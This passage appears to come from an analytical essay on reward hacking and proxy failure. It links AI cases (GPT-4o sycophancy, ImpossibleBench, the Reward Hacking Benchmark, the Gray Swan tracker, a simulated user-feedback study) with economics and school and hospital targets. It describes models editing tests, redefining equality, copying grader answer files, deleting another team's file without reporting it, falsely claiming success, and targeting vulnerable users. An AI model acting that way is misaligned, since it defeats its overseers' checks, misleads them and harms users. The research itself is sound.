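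OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Its A/B tests judge a model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on such a test, so the test was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

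OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A compliment may be welcome in one conversation but harmful to someone who receives it every day for a year, and a rating collected after one answer can't measure that harm.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback fits Popper's argument for changes that people can undo. But OpenAI caught the problem quickly because it was easy to see. If the update had slowly made users more dependent on the chatbot, OpenAI would probably have missed it in a weekend of monitoring.

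OpenAI did not report how many users the update harmed, or how badly. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it had not announced it in advance. Afterwards it concluded that no launch is really small, and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Programming tasks are narrower than conversation, and their proxy is usually a set of automatic tests that a program passes or fails. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily language models exploit such tests. They took short, self-contained exercises from LiveCodeBench and real faults in larger pieces of software from SWE-bench, and used a language model to alter the tests so that no correct program could pass.

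In the "one-off" version of a problem, one expected answer is wrong: the specification might imply that a function should return 4, while the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. The models' instructions in the main trials were to leave the tests unmodified, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification. Any pass therefore counted as cheating, and the ideal score was zero.

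GPT-5, the best of the tested models at the ordinary versions of these problems, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Part of the 76% may reflect confusion, since a programmer could take a single odd test as a correction to the specification. Confusion is a much weaker explanation for the 54%, because nobody could read two contradictory tests that way.

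Some models edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that every comparison came out true, or wrote programs that counted how often a test had called them and changed their answers accordingly. Others recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. The Claude models mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

These tasks were marginal in most senses. Each asked for a small piece of code in a test environment and allowed at most ten submissions. Ten random draws would be weak optimisation, but a model that can work out how the tests operate isn't drawing at random, and programmers don't ordinarily fix a bug by redefining equality. Most of the search probably took place during training or in the model's reasoning before its first submission. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks was 33% with a single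 submission and 38% when more were allowed. So neither the size of a task nor the number of attempts is a good measure of how hard a system searches.

The wording of the instructions affected cheating much more on some tasks than on others. On conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models stop and flag the problem for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made the models worse at the ordinary problems.

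### Shortcuts when honest work would succeed

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete without cheating. The share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. It found a file of answers intended for the grader and copied them in two steps.

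Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks but the same shortcuts. The cheating rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Even the two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, although increases that small could be chance. When models had to complete a chain of steps, cheating rose sharply once the chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the agent couldn't check for itself, because the grade for that step depended on hidden data.

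The hard version of a task affected the world about as little as the standard version did. The two differed in how much work an agent could save by cheating, which seems a better guide to when a proxy will fail than the size of the task. Designers can also reduce that saving by making cheating harder. When Thaman hid the graders' files and made the checks stricter, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

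In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests newer models on ordinary tasks for AI agents. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available to the public, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, at the high end of the range, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

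In one scenario, an agent had the routine task of freeing up space in a cache that several teams shared. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

All the models faced the same tasks, so task size cannot explain why their rates of exploiting the proxy ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. One of the most capable models had the lowest rate, which is evidence against the idea that a more capable system must exploit its proxy more often. The results don't show why the rates differ, because developers use different data, reward signals and safety training. The confidence intervals are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

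Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models are less likely to do well by having seen them in training. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public evaluations itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

An agent may take far-reaching action to achieve a narrow goal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in one evaluation had taken such action, apparently mainly to learn how they were being scored.

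### Simulated training on users' approval

OpenAI withdrew its update before anyone could see where longer training on users' ratings would lead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a company that continues such training. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

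The simulation used 128,000 opening situations in four settings, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Travel and other bookings | Good news about a booking, which they couldn't check | To claim success after an error, or to talk users out of booking |
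| Advice about a risky choice | A conversation that followed a pleasant first experience | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model had given acceptable answers, except for some in the advice setting. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

These simulated users preferred the harmful answer from the start, so their ratings were never a valid proxy for their welfare, even for small steps. Smaller steps would have slowed the damage but not prevented it.

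Fresh data did not help either. It had often delayed the decline in experiments with a gold reward, where new labels could correct the proxy, but in this simulation each new batch of ratings repeated the same mistake, and training on it made the mistake worse. Frequent retraining therefore protects a company only if the new feedback contains information the old feedback lacked.

Williams and colleagues also tested a version of the personal-problems setting in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and reserved its harmful encouragement for them.

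Harmful answers given only to a small group of users would be hard to detect from averages. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good answers, and the other 2% are vulnerable users who approve only of harmful ones. A model that treats everyone alike can get at most 98% approval, by giving good answers, but a model that can tell the groups apart can get 100% by giving the vulnerable users harmful ones. If the original model would have given a vulnerable user the harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the new model always does, the new model's divergence from the original is 6.9 nats in those conversations. Averaged over all users, it is only 0.14 nats, so a limit on the average would do little to prevent this.

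The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues added safety data to the training, the models did better on these tests but remained nearly as harmful in the simulated conversations. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though in some settings the trained models then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

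All these results come from simulated deployment, in which researchers wrote the instructions that made some users gullible and language models produced the ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic and that their simulated ratings don't represent most people's in every setting, but argue that at least a minority of people could plausibly give such ratings. The study is good evidence of how training on such feedback affects models, but it doesn't show how common the feedback is. The GPT-4o update suggests that real users' ratings also favour agreement to some extent.

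A model can adapt to feedback even when nobody retrains it. For example, an agent that rewrites a post each time it sees how widely people shared the last version could drift towards outrage within one session. Pan and others described this kind of pressure in 2024, and *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, examines it with deliberately faulty tests. The models could revise their programs but not the tests, so when a test wrongly failed a correct program, the right response was to leave the program unchanged. Even the latest models often changed it to fit the test. Extra training on faulty tests reduced the problem but did not remove it. This study was also a simulation, and its feedback was wrong from the first round.

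### How much harm people have recorded

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaviour by AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% of the reports as causing no real damage, 38.1% as causing a loss that the user could recover from, 17.1% as causing damage that was difficult to put right, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

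Only 6% of these reports are about reward hacking, and many of the others describe agents that did more than users had asked. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did its job. The collection also can't provide a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

Researchers who look for cheating in test records may miss some of it. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found cheating by models that nobody had prompted to cheat. It used a language model to review their actions and treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its figures reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute measures of any model's behaviour.

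Whether stronger optimisation caused the behaviour is the hardest thing to learn from such records. Thaman comes closest to testing this by comparing two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, cheated in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task and is what one would expect from the claim about strong search. But the models differ in their whole later training, and Thaman describes the comparison as observational. It also doesn't measure how far either model moved from its starting point, so the results don't show where the two fall on an over-optimisation curve.

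Most recorded reward hacking has been fairly harmless, but people disagree about what this shows. It may mean that flawed proxies mostly cause nuisances, which developers notice and fix, as OpenAI did, or that the systems had too little power to do much harm. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences could grow with capability even if models cheat no more often. If the rate of cheating fell from 50% to 1% while the average harm per case rose a thousandfold, the expected harm per task would still be 20 times as great.

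Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a shortcut which is harmless in a test could become a massive failure in a complex real task. They sort exploits into four levels, from wordiness and sycophancy at the bottom to tampering with tests and tools at the top, and expect systems to climb these levels as optimisation pressure increases.

The levels describe what a system exploits, not how much damage it does. Models in *ImpossibleBench* reached the top level by editing test files, which did negligible direct harm, while the sycophantic GPT-4o was at the bottom level and affected the public. None of these studies gave systems with the same flaw different amounts of access and compared the harm, so they can't show whether today's harmless shortcuts would become dangerous in systems with more power.

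## Evidence from economics and public targets

Economists used explicit measures of value long before reward models existed, and they teach that these measures hold only for small changes. Governments have also tied money and careers to numerical targets, so there is evidence about how people respond when they are judged by a proxy.

### What a price measures

In nineteenth-century England water was free and diamonds were expensive, although nobody can live without water. *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (Heal, 1999) explains that a good's price equals what it is worth to the marginal buyer, the person who would drop out if the price rose slightly. Other buyers might pay far more rather than go without, but they don't determine the price. If slightly more of the good became available, people who value it at about the current price would buy it, so the price measures what a little more of the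 good is worth. In the terms of the step condition, prices in a well-functioning market are the gradient of social welfare.

Suppose a town uses 900 units of water a day, and that when it has Q units, one more is worth 10 − Q/100 dollars. The price is then $1. Losing x units costs the town their total value, which is x + x²/200 dollars.

| Units lost | Units × price | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $10.50 |
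| 100 | $100 | $150 |
| 450 | $450 | $1,463 |
| 900 | $900 | $4,950 |

Multiplying the number of units lost by the price works well for 10 units but misses more than four-fifths of the lost value for 900. The same method overstates large gains. A hundred extra units would be worth only $50, and any beyond that would be worth nothing.

Prices can mislead even about small changes, because they depend on who has money. If a merchant moves a sack of rice from a village where people can pay $10 to a city where they will pay $12, its market value rises by $2, but the villagers may go hungry. Heal points out that people in poor countries have little influence on the world price of food because they have few dollars.

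### The dispute over $33 trillion

In 1997 the ecological economist Robert Costanza and colleagues published an estimate in *Nature* of what the world's ecosystems are worth to people. They took values per hectare from existing studies of services such as pollination and flood control, then multiplied them by the area of each type of ecosystem. They valued open ocean at only $252 per hectare per year, but it covers so much area that it contributed about $8 trillion. The total was about $33 trillion a year, more than the world's gross national product.

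Toman (1998), in *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services*, objected to estimating a total value at all. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Toman's best-known remark, that the estimated total was "a serious underestimate of infinity". People could not live without at least some of these services, so no finite sum could compensate for the loss of them all.

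The town's water shows how a total can be infinite when every price is finite. Suppose the price doubled each time the supply halved. Price times quantity would stay at $900, but each halving would cost the town the same $624. Because the supply could halve any number of times before it reached zero, the total loss would have no limit.

*Issues in Science and Technology* also describes an error in the opposite direction. A strip of trees 40 feet wide along a river might remove three-quarters of the pollution running off nearby fields. If each further 40 feet removes three-quarters of what remains, the sixth strip removes about a thousandth as much pollution as the first. Valuing all such woodland at the rate for the first strip would greatly overvalue most of it. Multiplying area by a single rate can therefore give a value far too low for the loss of everything and far too high for one more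 hectare of something plentiful.

Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1998), in *The value of ecosystem services*, replied that national accounts also multiply prices by quantities, and that they report farming's output even though farming is indispensable too. They rejected another critic's claim that the total could not exceed GNP, pointing out that GNP leaves out benefits that nobody buys or sells. They corrected the GNP they had compared their total with from $18 trillion, the 1987 figure, to about $25 trillion. They also agreed that changes far from current conditions require models that allow for thresholds and irreversible damage. Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014) still described the original total as a crude underestimate.

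The comparison with national accounts is fair, but it justifies the $33 trillion only as an accounting figure. Nobody uses GNP to work out what people would lose if all production stopped. Calculating a true total would require knowing how prices behave when services are scarce. Heal doubts that anyone can estimate this even for water, because food prices, incomes and much else would change at the same time.

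Large decisions don't always need such a total. When New York City had to secure its drinking water, a filtration plant would have cost about $9 billion, including running costs, while restoring the Catskills watershed cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. The city could choose without knowing what the watershed was worth, because it was comparing two ways of meeting a need it had to meet anyway.

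### How far cost–benefit analysis errs

Standard cost–benefit analysis converts each year's net benefit into today's money with a discount rate and adds up the results. The discount rate depends on how fast people are getting richer, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Analysts usually treat that growth as fixed, but a large enough project changes it. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, worked out how much this matters.

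In the simplest case, well-being is the logarithm of consumption, and a project raises consumption once by 10%. The standard method gives a gain of 0.1. The true gain is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, so the method overstates the benefit by about 5%. For a project that doubled consumption, the overstatement would be 44%. A project that raises a country's consumption by a tenth is enormous, so the standard method works for a wide range of project sizes when value changes this smoothly. The example does not include thresholds at which value drops suddenly, as when a bridge collapses or a fishery fails.

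Dietz and Hepburn then used DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, to evaluate a 200-year programme to hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. The result depends on η (eta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At η = 0.5, with a discount rate of 1% a year on well-being itself, the standard method undervalued the programme by $25 trillion, roughly 30% of its true value. Some of that gap arises because they express the true value as an equivalent rise in consumption today, and a rise of about $80 trillion would also be far from marginal.

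At η = 1, two of the three versions of the standard method rejected a programme that the full calculation approved. The results differed because the programme's value was close to zero, so in this model the wrong decision would have done little harm.

The other case was the Nam Theun II dam in Laos. Its yearly net benefits ranged from minus $240 million during construction to $250 million in operation, in a country that consumed about $2.5 billion a year. For η up to 1.5, the standard method produced sizeable errors but led to the right conclusion. For η between 3 and 3.75, at least one version of the method led to the wrong conclusion.

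In the main climate results, the choice of η mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods favoured the programme at η = 0.5 and rejected it above 1.5. Economists have defended values across and beyond that range. An analyst who carefully allows for the size of a project can therefore still get the answer wrong because of one disputed number in the model of value.

### When the first step does harm

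Prices are a good guide to small changes only if the rest of the economy is working reasonably well. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for an ideal economy cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer the best policy.

Suppose a monopolist makes a chemical for $20 a unit, and each unit does $50 of damage to a river. Buyers value the Qth unit at 100 − Q dollars. The monopolist maximises profit by producing 40 units and charging $60 for each. Competing firms would produce 80 and charge $20. The industry's net value is what buyers gain from the chemical, minus the cost of making it and the damage to the river.

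| Arrangement | Units made | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | $400 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | −$800 |
| Monopoly, $50 tax per unit | 15 | $337.50 |
| Competition, $50 tax per unit | 30 | $450 |

Either reform makes matters worse if carried out in full on its own, but the two together give the best possible result. Competition does harm from the first extra unit, which buyers value at nearly $60 but which costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage. Increasing competition gradually would not help, because a regulator who ignored the river would count that unit as a gain of about $40. A small tax, by contrast, improves matters, and a tax of $20 would bring the monopolist to the ideal output of 30 units even without competition.

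Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that partial reforms aren't guaranteed to succeed, though it doesn't imply that they usually fail. In this case, a reformer who understood both faults would do better to make two large changes at once than to test either alone.

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), with teachers as one of their examples. A bonus for test scores may lead a teacher to work harder, but it also means she gives up potential earnings when she spends time on anything other than raising scores.

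How much damage this does depends on how the teacher finds the extra time. Suppose she spends 20 hours a week on tested material and 20 on everything else, and the benefit to her pupils is the square root of the first number plus the square root of the second. If a stronger bonus leads her to add two tested hours for each untested hour she drops, the benefit first rises from 8.9 to a peak of 9.5, at 40 tested hours and 10 untested, so a moderate bonus helps her pupils. A bonus strong enough to make her drop all the untested hours reduces the benefit to 7.7, which is below the starting level.

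Suppose instead that she will work exactly 40 hours and finds both kinds of work equally agreeable. She is content to divide her time as the school asks if there is no bonus, but with any bonus, even a dollar, she earns the most by spending all 40 hours on tested material, and the benefit falls to 6.3. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be the best contract when essential work can't be measured, no matter how strongly the employee would respond to a bonus.

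### What people did when targets tightened

Some teachers respond to a test target by changing their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched for this in Chicago's public schools, using the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave to every question on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and grew unusually little the next, and whose answer sheets contained unlikely patterns, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions. The two signs rarely occur together in classes where nobody cheated. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

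In 2002 the school system allowed more than 100 classrooms to be retested under supervision to check the method. In the classes most suspected of cheating, the year's average gain in reading fell from 28.8 points to 12.6 on the retest, below the citywide average of 14.3. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer sheets kept gains of about 21 points.

The city had strengthened the incentives in 1996 and 1997. It put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and in three grades it stopped promoting pupils who scored too low. Jacob and Levitt compared classes before and after, using a strict definition of cheating that 1.1% of test results met. In classes one standard deviation below average in earlier achievement, probation raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65. In classes equally far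 above average, neither change had a significant effect.

These increases are large relative to 1.1%. Jacob and Levitt call the changes in incentives relatively minor, because the city closed no elementary school on probation in those years and the promotion rule did not affect teachers' pay. But they also report that staff saw probation as extremely undesirable, so the incentive may not have felt minor. The response depended on a class's position as well as the strength of the policy, since the same rules applied to strong classes that had little to gain. Opportunity also mattered, since cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests.

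English hospitals faced stronger pressure from 2001, when the government began publishing star ratings and managers of the worst hospitals could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reviewed the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), drawing mainly on official statistics and inquiries. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started when patients entered the department. Some ambulance services also altered their recorded response times to meet an eight-minute target.

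The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their vision over two years as a result. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of diversion, which did not require anyone to falsify anything. Bevan and Hood could not say whether the targets did more good than harm, because nobody had systematically measured what hospitals gave up to meet them.

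Experiments can isolate the strength of an incentive better than either study. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 of them in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). Participants typically rolled a die in private and received money according to the number they reported. On average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. But in *Incentives and Cheating* (2017), Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy found that people lied more for larger sums once they were certain that nobody could find them out. These results count against the idea that more pressure on a proxy always produces more cheating, but they don't settle how people behave under targets like England's, because $50 is small compared with a career.

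A weak incentive can be worse than none. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli pupils from door to door to collect for charity. On average, unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels, pairs who received 1% of their takings collected 154, and pairs who received 10% collected 219. The likely explanation is that payment weakened the pupils' sense of doing a good deed, and 1% was too little to make up for it.

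### From rat tails to reward models

Yohan John and colleagues argue in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (2024) that such failures share a structure and can occur without deliberate cheating. A "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy for it. Agents that produce more of the proxy with fewer resources do better, which tends to weaken the link between the proxy and the goal.

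The title of John and colleagues' paper refers to colonial Hanoi, where French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. The paper describes the same structure in the brain, where dopamine signals help to guide behaviour and addictive drugs trigger them directly, and in peahens that judge a mate by his tail. John and colleagues argue that this pressure doesn't inevitably lead to collapse, because other forces can contain it. For example, predators eat peacocks whose tails are too large, and a firm that pursues a useless metric may go bankrupt.

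In a commentary published alongside the article, Wendy Higgins and colleagues, writing about measurement in psychology, argued that making a proxy easier to read and compare can make it less faithful to what it represents, even before anyone exploits it. In another, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues wanted the account to include people who understand a request but choose to satisfy only its wording. Evolution also has no goal, so it is unclear what a burdensome tail fails to achieve. The theory identifies a shared pattern but doesn't estimate how much pressure makes a proxy fail, so it can't replace measurements in any particular system.

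The arithmetic of prices applies fairly directly to AI, because the weights in a reward signal act as prices. They determine how much of one quality a model will give up for another, and developers choose them by observing models that behave much like the current one. The theory of second best has a parallel in the GPT-4o update, in which changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have done harm in combination.

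Evidence about human cheating transfers less well to models. A Chicago teacher who altered answer sheets knew what the test was for and risked her job. Conscience and fear probably kept many of her colleagues honest, but the model that wrote the fridge summary had neither. Recent language models are somewhat closer to the teacher, since they can recognise a faulty test and have instructions not to exploit it. Even so, larger rewards may affect them more than they affected people rolling dice. A model is also unlikely to become less charitable because it is offered a 1% commission.

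Institutions can revise a target once they see its effects, and AI developers can often act faster, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Both groups need information from outside the proxy. The Bristol hospital's waiting-time figures for new patients were improving while people lost their sight, and the harm became known because the eye doctors had kept their own records of it.
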